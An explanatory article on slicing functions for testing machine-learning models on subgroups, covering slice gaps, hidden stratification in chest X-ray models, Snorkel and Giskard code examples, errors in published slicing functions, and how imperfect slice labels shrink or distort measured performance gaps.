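# Slicing functions: testing machine-learning models on subgroups defined by imperfect rules

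## What slices and slicing functions are, and what an average hides

In machine learning, a slicing function is a short program that picks out a subgroup of a dataset, called a slice. It takes one example at a time, such as a comment or an X-ray, and returns 1 if the example seems to belong to the slice and 0 if it does not. Developers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy, the share of examples held back from training that it gets right. They write slicing functions because this average can stay high while the model does badly on a subgroup that somebody cares about.

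Suppose a classifier that sorts online comments into toxic and harmless is tested on 10,000 comments, 500 of which mention a particular religion. It gets 350 of those 500 right, an accuracy of 0.70, and 9,025 of the other 9,500, an accuracy of 0.95. A developer who sees only the overall accuracy of 0.9375 finds nothing to worry about, although the error rate on comments that mention the religion is six times the rate on the rest. Those comments make up 5% of the test set but 24% of the errors.

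The arithmetic behind this is a weighted mean, in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

overall accuracy = 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9375

The smaller group has a weight of 0.05, so it has little effect on overall accuracy. If accuracy on the religion comments fell to 0.50, no better than a coin toss, overall accuracy would drop by one percentage point, to 0.9275.

A slice is a subgroup that someone cares about, like these 500 comments. The slice gap is the model's accuracy on the slice minus its accuracy on the rest of the data, here 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25.

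### A gap in chest X-rays

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a neural network that looks for diseases in chest X-rays. Its data came from CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels for fourteen conditions. These include pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung. They measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The network reached 0.87 on pneumothorax, close to the figure in earlier published work.

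A radiologist then read through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. CXR-14 has no label for drains, so the radiologist added one to the test images. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

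Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that a model performs differently on subgroups that nobody has labelled in the data. They suspect that the network learned to rely on the drain as a cue. They also acknowledge that small untreated cases are hard to see and that radiologists commonly miss them too, so some of the gap may be due to the difficulty of those cases. The finding concerns one network and one dataset, and a more thoroughly trained detector might not have the same gap.

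The same team tested whether any dataset, cut into enough pieces, would turn up a bad piece by luck. They used CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five finer ones. They trained a network on the broad classes alone, then scored it separately on each finer class. The score on the worst finer class could be more than 30 points below the score on the broad class that contained it. When they shuffled the finer labels at random within each broad class, the variance between the groups fell by 66% on average. Most of the variance therefore depended on the content of the pictures, though a fair part did not.

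They also produced a gap on purpose. Removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data cut accuracy on dolphins from 0.78 to 0.64, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

### Recorded fields and approximate rules

If CXR-14 had included a column for chest drains, one database query would have found the gap. Some slices are defined by values already recorded in the data, so nobody has to guess which examples belong. *AutoSlicer* (2022), which describes a system that searches for slices automatically, defines a slice as the examples that satisfy a condition on their recorded features, such as "country is Japan and device is phone".

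Other slices have no matching column in the data, so a rule has to approximate one. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses the running example of a developer who notices that a toxicity classifier has marked a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. The developer suspects a pattern and wants to find every comment in the dataset that relates to Muslims. A quick way to do this is to use a regular expression, a search pattern for text, that matches "muslim" or "islam" in upper or lower case. This is a slicing function, and it makes two kinds of mistakes. It misses comments that refer to Muslims indirectly by mentioning Saudi Arabia or Turkey. It also matches "Islamabad", so it includes a complaint about the traffic there.

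Some notation keeps the rule apart from the thing it is after. Write λ(x) for the slicing function's answer on example x, which is 1 or 0. Write s(x) for true membership: whether x really belongs to the slice that the developer means. The computer can produce λ(x) for every example in seconds, while s(x) usually stands nowhere in the data. Examples with λ(x) = 1 are flagged and the others are unflagged. Suppose that in the test set of 10,000 the pattern flags 400 comments, and that a patient reader who checked everything would find the following:

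| | Truly in the slice | Not in the slice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 200 | 9,400 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Slice precision, written p, is the share of flagged examples that truly belong (300 of 400, or 0.75). Slice recall is the share of true members that the function flags (300 of 500, or 0.60). The missed share, written q, is the share of unflagged examples that truly belong (200 of 9,600, or about 0.02). A rule can have poor recall and a tiny missed share because the 200 overlooked comments are 40% of the 500 true members but only about 2% of the 9,600 unflagged examples.

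Researchers often fold precision and recall into one score, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a rule needs both good precision and good recall to have a good F1. Yang and colleagues give an example from 196 test sentences for hotel reviews. A search for the word "location" found about one in seventeen of the sentences about location, a recall of 0.059. Even with perfect precision, its F1 would be 0.11. A longer pattern with terms such as "walk", "near" and "neighborhood" raised recall to 0.65, but only after they had read 30% of the true location examples to choose the words. The set has only about 33 such examples, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the small sample can't explain such a large difference between the two patterns.

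All of these scores assume that the developer has decided what belongs in the slice. For example, one comment that the Muslim pattern misses complains about Turkey under its governing party. Reasonable readers could disagree about whether that comment is about Muslims or about Turkish politics, and the pattern's recall depends on which reading the developer chooses.

### Why the wanted attribute is seldom on record

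People who collect a dataset record what they need for their own purpose, and questions about a subgroup usually come later, after somebody has seen the model fail. One exception is CivilComments, a dataset in which crowdworkers noted by hand which groups each comment mentions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models, used it for its toxicity test because of the "unique availability" of these notes. The notes made it possible to show that one early Anthropic model scored 61.0% overall, 62.8% on comments that mention Christians and 54.7% on comments that mention Muslims.

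Developers can pay people to add the missing column. Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would charge $432 to mark one attribute in 6,000 comments. That is cheap, but developers rarely need only one attribute. Ré, Niu and colleagues (2019) describe *Overton*, Apple's system for building and monitoring models in its products, and report that a single application commonly has hundreds of important subsets. At the crowdworkers' rate, marking a hundred attributes would cost over $43,000, and marking new data would cost more. Some subsets are also very rare. One might make up only 0.1% of the queries to a question-answering product but matter a great deal because the product's advertisement features it. A random sample of 10,000 queries would contain about ten of them. Apple's engineers therefore mark out slices such as "nutrition-related queries" with rules that "heuristically (and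 so imperfectly) define subsets of data" (Ré and colleagues).

Medicine has the same problem, even though it keeps more records than most fields. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes slicing by recorded categories as the standard approach in medicine, but notes that it cannot detect failures caused by properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the failures that matter to clinicians do not always match the recorded fields available to developers.

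Developers seem to choose slices that are easy to create. Yang and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where people share model evaluations. Of the projects' 282 slices, 124 used existing annotations such as the language of a text, 109 used a simple computation such as its length, and 46 matched a text pattern. Only three, which sorted texts by topic, needed anything more elaborate. Another research team listed 41 behaviours that a language system should get right, and Yang and colleagues judged 32 of them hard to capture with a program, such as giving an author's own sentiment more weight than the sentiments of people the author quotes. The two sets of criteria barely resemble each other, though Yang's team was introducing a tool to fill this gap and had reason to stress it, and some ZenoHub users may have wanted nothing beyond length and language.

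### From labeling functions to slicing functions

The practice of writing rough rules and then accounting for their errors comes from work on training data. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed that experts who need thousands of labelled examples, but cannot label them all by hand, write labeling functions instead. Each labeling function is a program that guesses an example's task label or abstains. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Snorkel*, which describes the software that grew out of this proposal. Their function takes a sentence that names a chemical and a disease. If the word "causes" stands between the two names, the function labels the sentence as asserting a causal link when the chemical comes first, and as not asserting one when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains.

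Such a program did not have to be right every time. Training on labels from several imperfect sources is called weak supervision. It typically uses a label model, a statistical model that estimates each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree and then combines their labels.

Labelling functions were attractive because they were quick to write. In the *Snorkel* study, researchers from biomedical fields spent a day learning the method, including 2.5 hours for writing functions to find married couples in news articles. Models trained on the output of those functions reached an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of hand labels. Eight of the fourteen participants matched or beat the hand labels, and individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. A model trained on the complete set of hand labels scored 54.2, higher than any participant's. Still,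 the study showed that people with little background in machine learning can turn what they know into usable though faulty code within hours.

In *Slice-based Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), from the same Stanford group, applied this kind of code to subgroups. Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect cyclists at night. The developer writes one function that tells night from day by pixel brightness, and another that uses an existing object detector to look for a bicycle, with or without a rider. Both functions will make mistakes, because a tunnel is dark even at noon and a bicycle chained to a fence has no rider. Chen and colleagues account for such errors by defining the slice, s(x), as an unobserved variable and the slicing function, λ(x), as a "noisy specification" of it. A Stanford AI Lab post that presented slicing functions as a new idea classed them as weak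 supervision because they are noisy in this way.

The code for a slicing function differs only slightly from that for a labeling function, but the change in what it estimates matters more. A labeling function estimates the answer to the task because nobody has labelled the training data. When a developer tests a model on a slice, the right answers are already available, and the slicing function estimates which examples belong to the slice. An error in λ(x) therefore puts some examples in the wrong group but doesn't change whether the model's prediction for each example is marked correct.

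Developers use slicing functions in three ways. The simplest is measurement, in which they run λ over a labelled test set and compare the model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged examples. Another is prediction. Suppose the developer of the toxicity classifier is about to release it on a new site where 20% of comments mention the religion, instead of 5%. If the model keeps its accuracy of 0.70 on those comments and 0.95 on the others, its overall accuracy there will be 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.90. The developer can calculate this before anyone labels comments from the new site, but must use the slicing function to estimate how common the slice is there.

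The remaining use is training, which Chen and colleagues intended. Their model uses the slicing functions' output as a guide to where it needs extra capacity. In Snorkel Flow, a commercial product from Snorkel AI, users can apply slicing functions to a dataset to analyse a model or choose data for review, but they cannot use the resulting slices directly to train a model.

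## How practitioners write slicing functions

The writer of a slicing function mainly has to choose what evidence to use. The two functions for the self-driving car use pixel brightness and the output of another model. Other functions search for a word, measure a text's length, read a recorded field or use the tested model's own predictions. In the Python code below, `x` is one example, `x.text` is its text, and True and False serve as 1 and 0.

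### Kinds of slicing function

Many slicing functions search for a word or a pattern. The one for comments about Muslims needs only a line of real work:

```python
def mentions_islam(x):
    return bool(re.search(r"muslim|islam", x.text, re.IGNORECASE))
```

Some products offer the same kind of search without code. In Galileo's *Dataset Slices*, a guide to a commercial evaluation tool, a user types "star wars" into a search box, saves the matching reviews as a slice and tracks the model's performance on them across training runs. The slice would miss reviews about Star Wars that don't contain the phrase, such as one that mentions only Darth Vader.

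Another kind of function computes a property of the example, most often its length. Chen and colleagues wrote several for a task called textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. This one flags short hypotheses:

```python
def short_hypothesis(x):
    return len(x.hypothesis.split()) < 5
```

Chen and colleagues also flagged premises of fewer than 15 words and premises of more than 100. Length functions rarely miscount, although this one splits the text at spaces and would count a whole Chinese paragraph as one word. Length is a less reliable guide to what the developer cares about. They chose long premises because the key information in them is usually harder to find, but the function would flag a 120-word premise that gives the answer in its first line and miss a 90-word premise in which the answer is hard to find.

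If the data already has the right column, the function only has to read it:

```python
def japan_phone(x):
    return x.country == "Japan" and x.device == "phone"
```

DataRobot's *Sliced insights* documents a commercial modelling platform that lets users build a slice from up to three such filters joined by "and". Recorded fields can also mislead, because somebody chose their categories for another purpose. Yang and colleagues used Amazon's product categories as slices of customer reviews and warned that categories such as clothes and sports overlap. A shop has to file running shorts under one of them, so a slice built from the other will miss reviews of the shorts.

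A function can also call a second model. To find video frames with a bus in them, Chen and colleagues ran an existing object detector and kept the objects to which it gave a probability above 0.5. In outline:

```python
def has_bus(x):
    return detector(x.image)["bus"] > 0.5
```

Lowering the threshold flags more of the real buses, but also more lorries that resemble buses. Giskard's *Create data slices*, a guide to an open-source testing library, includes a similar function for text. The function runs an emotion classifier and keeps examples that score at least 0.9 for a chosen emotion, such as anger. It passes only the first 512 characters of each text to the classifier, so it will miss anger that appears only later in a long complaint. A language model can also select examples by answering a yes-or-no question about each one.

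Finally, a function can use the output of the model under test:

```python
def unsure(x):
    return max(x.probs) < 0.6
```

Here `x.probs` holds the probabilities that the tested model assigns to the possible answers, and the function flags examples for which the highest is below 0.6. A developer can also slice by the prediction itself, for example by taking every comment that the classifier marks as toxic. Accuracy on that slice is the share of those comments that really are toxic, which is the classifier's precision and doesn't measure how many toxic comments it missed. The slice also changes with the model, so if a new version marks fewer comments as toxic, the old and new scores come from different comments. Low accuracy on the "unsure" slice is unsurprising, because a good model assigns lower probabilities to its answers where it often makes mistakes, but slices of this kind can help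 predict performance on new data.

### From function to score

The open-source library Snorkel turns such programs into scores in four steps. This example flags numbers below 20:

```python
@slicing_function()                           # 1. write
def under_20(x):
    return x.num < 20

S = PandasSFApplier([under_20]).apply(df)     # 2. apply
df_slice = slice_dataframe(df, under_20)      # 3. cut
scorer = Scorer(metrics=["accuracy"])         # 4. score
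scorer.score_slices(S, golds, preds, probs)
```

The line that starts with @ is a decorator, which wraps an ordinary Python function in an object that the rest of the library can use. The applier then runs the function on every row of `df`, a table of examples, and stores the outputs in `S`. If the developer lists several functions, `S` has a column for each. The third step returns a table of only the flagged rows, which makes them easier to read. The last step takes `S`, the correct labels (`golds`), the model's predictions (`preds`) and its probabilities (`probs`). As Snorkel's documentation describes, it returns the chosen metrics for the whole dataset and for each slice.

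The library's developers test this scoring code on the numbers 5, 10, 19, 22 and 25. The slice contains the three numbers below 20. Overall accuracy is 3/5, and accuracy on the slice is 2/3. Snyk's *How to use the snorkel.analysis.Scorer function in snorkel* reprints the test.

The output has no score for the rest of the data, which the slice gap requires. The developer can work it out by subtraction. Three right answers in total, less two in the slice, leaves one right out of two, or 0.50, so the slice gap is 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17. Comparing the slice with the overall figure instead would give 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07. In general, if the slice makes up a share w of the data,

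slice accuracy − overall accuracy = (1 − w) × slice gap

For the religion comments, where w = 0.05, the two comparisons nearly agree (−0.2375 and −0.25). When a slice covers 60% of the data, as in the test, comparing it with the overall score shows less than half of the gap.

Slicing functions in Snorkel are a subtype of labeling functions, so besides yes and no they can return −1, which labeling functions use to abstain. Snorkel's applier has a fault-tolerant setting that also outputs −1 whenever a function fails on an example, for instance because a field is empty. Because Python treats every number except zero as true, code that only checks whether the answer is "true" will put the failed examples in the slice. A developer who uses this setting should therefore count the −1s before computing any scores.

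Giskard also uses a decorator called `slicing_function`, but lets the developer choose whether the function receives a single cell, a row or the whole table. These functions can take settings, so one function for age can produce a slice of passengers over 20 and another of passengers over 60. According to Giskard's guide, slicing functions "are not sub-datasets" but functions that users can apply to new data, such as the data a released model receives.

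The same guide contains a good example of how a function can fail without any error message. It uses the passenger list of the *Titanic*, and its whole-table function is supposed to return only the passengers above a given age. The key line is:

```python
df['Age'] = df['Age'] > threshold
```

This line replaces each passenger's age with True or False and removes nobody. It returns the full passenger list without the actual ages, so a model that relies on age would get meaningless values as input. The line should select rows, as in `df[df['Age'] > threshold]`.

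### Errors in published functions

Chen and colleagues printed the slicing functions for their experiments in an appendix, so readers can check them line by line. Most of them test for words. For CoLA, a dataset in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical, the function for the conjunction "or" comes down to one expression:

```python
return "or" in sentence
```

In Python this check is true whenever the letters "or" appear anywhere in the sentence. "He waited for more corn" contains them three times but has no conjunction. Several of the other functions have the same fault.

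| Letters tested | What the function is for | Words that also trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| "or" | conjunctions | for, word |
| "and" | conjunctions | hand, thousand |
| "but" | conjunctions | button, attribute |
| "all" | quantifiers | small, usually |
| "less" | comparatives | unless, homeless |
| "more" | comparatives | anymore, Baltimore |

These mistakes lower slice precision. The word "for" is common, so the slice for "or" probably contains many sentences that contain "for" but not "or", and the model's score on the slice partly measures its performance on those sentences.

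Capital letters cause the opposite problem, making functions miss sentences they should flag. The CoLA function for "where" looks for the word in lower case, so it flags "I know where he went" but misses "Where did he go?", unless the text is already in lower case. Another function flags sentences that use the same article more than once. It splits the sentence into words properly but treats "The" and "the" as different words, so it misses "The dog chased the cat".

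The function for negation fails completely. It has a list of negative words, such as "no", "not" and "never", and ends with this line:

```python
return any([x in negation_words for x in sentence])
```

The writer apparently expected `x` to run through the words of the sentence, but `sentence` is a string, and Python goes through a string one character at a time. For "He did not go", the code checks whether "H" is in the list of negative words, then "e", then the space, and so on. The shortest entry in the list, "no", has two letters, so no single character can match. The function would therefore return False for every sentence, even if the punctuation of the printed list were repaired. Replacing `sentence` with `sentence.lower().split()` would fix the loop, but the function would still miss "doesn't" because the list spells it "doesnt".

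Two functions for prepositions would stop with an error. Each is supposed to join the premise and the hypothesis, but the code is `sentence = premise + sentence`, which uses `sentence` before it has a value. In Snorkel's fault-tolerant setting, both functions would instead return −1 for every example.

The code that Chen and colleagues ran may have been different from the code they printed. They report scores for the negation slice, where their method scored less than one point below an ordinary model, but that slice would have been empty if the function never returned True. They also report results for sentences that end with an adverb, although the printed function for that slice compares each tag with "ADVERB" and spaCy, the language-processing library it calls, uses "ADV". The appendix is a poor source of code to copy, but its faults are not evidence against the experimental results.

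Some of the mismatch would remain even if the code had no bugs. Chen and colleagues took their slices from an earlier error analysis, which had built test sentences for each weakness. One set tested whether a model could recognise where a sentence ends without punctuation. To find similar cases in ordinary data, Chen and colleagues flagged sentences of fewer than five words and sentences that end with a verb or an adverb. "She left" meets both conditions, but few readers would struggle to find where it ends.

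The name of a slice can hide this sort of mismatch. Giskard's automatic scan of a classifier for ironic tweets reported a problem with tweets that contain "user", on which recall was 0.366, about 35% lower than on the whole test set. In the examples the scan listed, the word comes from "@user", a placeholder for an account name. The slice therefore seems to consist largely of tweets that address or mention another person, but someone who saw only its label might look for tweets about software users.

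### What people write in practice

The slicing functions that people share publicly are mostly simpler than Chen's. The 282 ZenoHub slices that Yang and colleagues examined use only 17 criteria. The two most common, a text's subject area and length, account for 126 of the slices, or 45%. Others include the language, the number of options in a multiple-choice question, and whether a piece of code uses a particular library. Only the topic criterion needed more than existing annotations or a simple program. Developers applied it with a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share.

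At least 28 of the slices depend on the tested model's output. They group examples by the form of the answer (15 slices), by the answer itself (5), or by whether standardising a prediction's format changes it (8). These slices can help a developer find formatting faults, such as a model writing a paragraph when the task calls for "yes" or "no". But as with comments marked as toxic, the slices will contain different examples when the model is updated.

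ZenoHub's developers had good reason to use simple criteria, because a language column takes no work to use and is rarely wrong. The survey also covers only the most popular projects on one website, and companies may keep more elaborate functions private. Still, the hypotheses that researchers form when they study errors by hand are often harder to program. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of models that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. The analysis produced eight hypotheses about the causes of errors, and Yang's team considered half of them hard to program, including the hypothesis that models struggle with pairs that require world knowledge.

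Their hotel-review test gives an idea of the work involved in writing a better pattern. This is the one that raised recall from 0.059 to 0.65:

```python
r"location|walk|far from|close to|neighborhood|near"
```

Yang and colleagues measured that recall on a set that included the 30% of location sentences they had read to choose the terms. They acknowledge that this overfits, meaning that the pattern fits those sentences better than it would fit new ones. If it matched every sentence they had read, its recall on the other 70% would be only 0.50, since 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65. The longer pattern can also produce more false matches. "Near" matches "nearly", and "walk" matches a complaint about the walk-in shower.

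Yang and colleagues could pick out the location sentences to read because the dataset already had labels for them. An ordinary dataset would not have such labels, so its developer would have to read about six sentences to find one about location, and far more to find one from a rarer slice.

### Patterns, filters and hand-picked examples

The documentation for Snorkel's commercial successor shows how one company has changed its approach. In version 25.1, Snorkel AI lets users define a slice by keyword or by regular expression, and supports no other kind of slicing function. Its example finds questions about disputes:

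```python
r"\b(appeal|appealed|dispute|disputed|disputes)\b"
```

The symbol `\b` marks the edge of a word, so this pattern avoids the fault in Chen's substring tests and does not match "appealing". But the writer has to list every form of each word. This list has "disputes" but not "appeals", so the slice excludes the question "How do appeals work?"

Version 25.1 also lets users correct the function's output by hand. They can tick or untick a slice for each example, or add examples to an exclusion list or to an inclusion list that overrides the function. These corrections improve the slice in the current dataset, but the function stays the same and will repeat its mistakes on new data.

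The templates no longer appear in the user guide for version 25.11. According to Snorkel AI, users now create slices "by directly assigning individual datapoints", either one at a time or by filtering the dataset and saving all the matching examples as a slice. Snorkel AI's *Dataviewer* page for version 25.1 already describes adding a filtered set of examples to a slice. The new wording was already in the guide for 25.6 and probably came with 25.5, when Snorkel AI relaunched the product around evaluating language-model applications and developing prompts for them.

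Snorkel AI's *User Guide v26.1* (March 2026) repeats the 25.11 text, but the technical reference for the same version, *snorkelai.sdk.develop.Slice*, still explains how to build a slicing function from a keyword template. Its example collects every instruction containing "capital". Programmers can apparently still write slicing functions, while the guide for everyone else now presents slices as filtered or hand-picked sets. The example keyword is ambiguous, since it would match questions about capital cities, capital letters and capital gains.

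Tools also differ in how they handle new data. Labelbox, a data-labelling platform, treats a slice as a saved search, so new examples that match the filters join it automatically. This is useful for monitoring a released model. A fixed list of examples is safer for comparing two versions of a model, because the score on a saved search can change when the examples change, even if the model stays the same.

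### Writing and checking a function

Before writing code, the developer should describe the slice in a sentence and decide whether a few borderline cases belong in it, such as the comment about Turkey's governing party.

The next step is to try the function on a few invented examples, including some that it should reject. A corrected function for "or", with three tests, could look like this:

```python
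def has_or(x):
    return bool(re.search(r"\bor\b", x.text, re.IGNORECASE))

assert has_or(Row(text="Tea or coffee?"))
assert has_or(Row(text="Or we could walk."))
assert not has_or(Row(text="She waited for him."))
```

`Row` makes a dummy example from the given text, and each `assert` line stops the program if the answer is wrong. Chen's printed version would fail the last two tests. Testing the negation function on a single sentence containing "not" would have revealed its error.

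After that, the developer should run the function on the real data and count the flagged examples. A count of zero, as with the negation function, or of the whole dataset, as with Giskard's passenger list, usually means a bug. The count also shows whether the slice is a useful size. Chen and colleagues dropped "why" and "how" from the CoLA slices because the dataset had too few examples of them. For textual entailment, their full list of prepositions covered a large part of the dataset, so they wrote separate functions for prepositions of time and of possession.

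Practitioners can estimate slice precision by reading a random sample of flagged examples. If 38 out of 50 belong to the slice, the estimate is 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.86, which is narrow enough to tell a decent function from a bad one.

Missed examples are harder to find. In the test set of 10,000 comments, about 2% of the unflagged comments belong to the slice, so a random sample of 100 unflagged comments would contain two on average and none about one time in eight. A quicker way to improve the function is to search the unflagged comments with a broader pattern, adding words such as "mosque", "Ramadan" and "Saudi", and read the matches. This search finds only the kinds of omission the developer has thought of, so it cannot replace a random sample for measuring recall. The final check needs examples that the developer did not use to write or improve the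 function.

Whoever decides which examples belong to a slice should do so without seeing whether the model got them right. Suppose a slice contains 300 examples and the model is right on 210 of them, an accuracy of 0.70. A developer browsing the model's errors then notices 40 more examples that belong to the slice and adds them by hand. Every addition is correct, but the model got all 40 wrong, so its accuracy on the slice falls to 210 out of 340, or 0.62. If the developer had also searched the model's right answers for missing members, the score might hardly have moved.

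## How slice-label errors distort measured performance

The developer of the toxicity classifier wants to know its accuracy on comments that mention Islam, but can measure accuracy only on the comments that a slicing function flags. Suppose a looser pattern than the one for "muslim" and "islam" flags 600 of the 10,000 test comments. Only 300 of them belong to the slice, so slice precision is 0.50. The slice has 500 members, so slice recall is 0.60. The classifier's true accuracy is still 0.70 on the slice and 0.95 on the rest. The gap between measured and true accuracy in each group depends on which members the pattern misses and which non-members it flags.

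### Errors unrelated to the model's mistakes

In the simplest case, the pattern's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Among the 500 members, the classifier's accuracy is 70% both on those the pattern catches and on those it misses. Among the other 9,500 comments, its accuracy is 95% both on those the pattern wrongly flags and on those it leaves alone. In general, slice-label error is unrelated if, given true membership s(x), the slicing function's output λ(x) is statistically independent of whether the model gets x right, and related otherwise.

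With unrelated error, the flagged comments are simply a mixture of the two groups. Write a1 for the model's true accuracy on the slice and a0 for its true accuracy on the rest. A share p of the flagged examples belongs to the slice, and so does a share q of the unflagged ones, which gives

flagged accuracy = p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0

unflagged accuracy = q·a1 + (1 − q)·a0

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p − q)·a1 − (p − q)·a0, so

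measured gap = (p − q) × (a1 − a0) = (p − q) × true gap

For the looser pattern, p is 0.50 and q is 200/9,400, or 0.021. Flagged accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.825, and unflagged accuracy is 0.945. The measured gap is −0.12, less than half the true gap of −0.25.

The factor p − q equals 1 only for a perfect slicing function, and it is zero if flagged examples are just as likely as unflagged ones to belong to the slice. Between those extremes, the measured gap has the right sign but is too small. Unrelated errors can't create a gap where none exists, because the formula gives zero when a1 equals a0. A developer with good reason to think the errors are unrelated could therefore treat a measured gap as an understatement, apart from sampling error.

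When a slice is rare, q is close to zero even if recall is poor, so the factor is roughly p and nearly all of the shrinkage comes from false positives. The original pattern for "muslim" and "islam" has the same recall as the looser one but a precision of 0.75, so its measured gap would be −0.18.

In *lBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) had a language model list typical surnames for several ethnic groups, then checked the lists against the 75.8 million records of the 1900 US census. The Chinese list covered 55% of Chinese residents, but only 19% of the people with a surname on it were Chinese, partly because names such as Law and Hay are also English or Scottish. The Japanese list covered just 26% of Japanese residents, but 71% of the people with a surname on it were Japanese. Chasalow and colleagues used the lists as input to a more careful method. If a researcher instead used them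 as yes-or-no rules, and the errors were unrelated to the outcome under study, the measured gap between Chinese residents and everyone else would be about 19% of the true gap. For Japanese residents it would be about 71%, even though the list misses almost three quarters of the group.

### The same formula for inferred race

Chasalow and colleagues also derive the formula itself, for a different purpose. They want to measure racial disparities in records that don't include race. A common approach is to estimate the probability of each group from a person's name and address, then assign the person to the likeliest group. For two groups within one area, they show that this changes the measured disparity by

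measured disparity − true disparity = −(true disparity) × (q + 1 − p)

q is the share of people assigned to the second group who belong to the first, and 1 − p is the share of those assigned to the first who belong to the second. Adding the true disparity to both sides gives a measured disparity of (p − q) × true disparity.

The condition is that the outcome is independent of a person's name, given race and geography. Within one area, the assigned group depends only on the name, so under this condition the wrong assignments are unrelated to the outcome. Even exact group probabilities for every name would not remove the bias, because it comes from turning those probabilities into a yes or a no.

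Fairness researchers had found versions of this result earlier. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved that noise of this kind multiplies a model's fairness gap by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of wrongly placed people in the two recorded groups. Since α is 1 − p and β is q, the factor is again p − q. They present it as a consequence of older work on training with wrong labels. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) give the same quantity, true gap × (1 − p + q), as an upper limit on the error. The algebra is settled, but whether the independence condition holds for a given slicing function is much less certain.

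### Errors related to the model's mistakes

Suppose the looser pattern catches the comments in the slice that are easy to classify. People who name the religion may make their meaning plain, while people who only allude to it may be sarcastic or rely on the reader's knowledge of the news. The classifier gets 255 of the 300 caught comments right, an accuracy of 0.85, but only 95 of the 200 that the pattern misses, or 0.475. Its true accuracy on the slice is still 0.70, or 350 out of 500.

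The pattern mistakenly flags 300 ordinary comments, and the classifier gets 285 of them right. Accuracy on all flagged comments is therefore 540/600, or 0.90. Accuracy on unflagged comments is 0.94, so the measured gap is −0.04, about a sixth of the true gap.

Cleaning out the false positives would help less than one might expect. If the developer removed all 300, flagged accuracy would be 0.85, still well above the true 0.70. A colleague who read through the flagged comments would find that every one belonged to the slice and might well conclude that the figure was sound. The remaining error depends on slice recall:

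0.85 − 0.70 = (1 − slice recall) × (accuracy on caught members − accuracy on missed members) = 0.40 × 0.375

So recall, which hardly mattered for a rare slice with unrelated error, matters a great deal here.

In an appendix, Chasalow and colleagues work out the bias when their independence condition fails. In the terms used for slices, it needs four accuracies: c on caught members, m on missed members, w on wrongly flagged examples and r on the remaining examples, which the function correctly leaves out. It also needs slice recall, R, and the share f of non-members that the function flags. Then

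measured gap − true gap = (1 − p)(w − c) + q(r − m) + (1 − R)(c − m) + f(w − r)

The first two terms come from mixing the groups and would be present even with unrelated error. The last two are zero if the model does equally well on caught and missed members, and equally well on caught and uncaught non-members. For the pattern that catches easy members, the four terms are 0.05, 0.01, 0.15 and 0. They add up to 0.21, the difference between −0.25 and −0.04, and most of it comes from the third term.

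### Why keyword rules tend to produce related error

A keyword rule and a text classifier use the same text, so the word that triggers the rule also affects the classifier's answer. The classifier would do equally well on comments with and without that word only by coincidence. It is harder to predict which group it will do better on. If the task requires knowing what a comment is about, an explicit mention probably helps, and the rule will select the slice members that are easier to classify.

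The word can also cause the classifier's mistakes. In Yang's example, the classifier may have marked harmless comments about Muslims as toxic because it had learned to treat the word "muslim" as a sign of toxicity. In that case, the pattern finds the comments the classifier gets wrong and misses the indirect ones it handles better. The classifier could also make the same mistake on many of the pattern's false positives, such as the complaint about traffic in Islamabad.

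If the classifier is right on 180 of the 300 caught members, 170 of the 200 missed members and 180 of the 300 wrongly flagged comments, flagged accuracy falls to 0.60 and the measured gap is −0.36, larger than the true gap. Slice-label errors can also reverse the sign of the gap. If the classifier is right on 285 of the 300 caught members but only 65 of the 200 missed ones, with accuracy on the wrongly flagged comments back at 0.95, measured accuracy is slightly higher on flagged comments than on unflagged ones.

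| What the pattern catches | Caught members | Missed members | Wrongly flagged | All flagged | All unflagged | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair cross-section | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.945 | −0.12 |
| Easy members | 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| Comments with a misleading word | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.36 |
| Members with no extra difficulty | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 |

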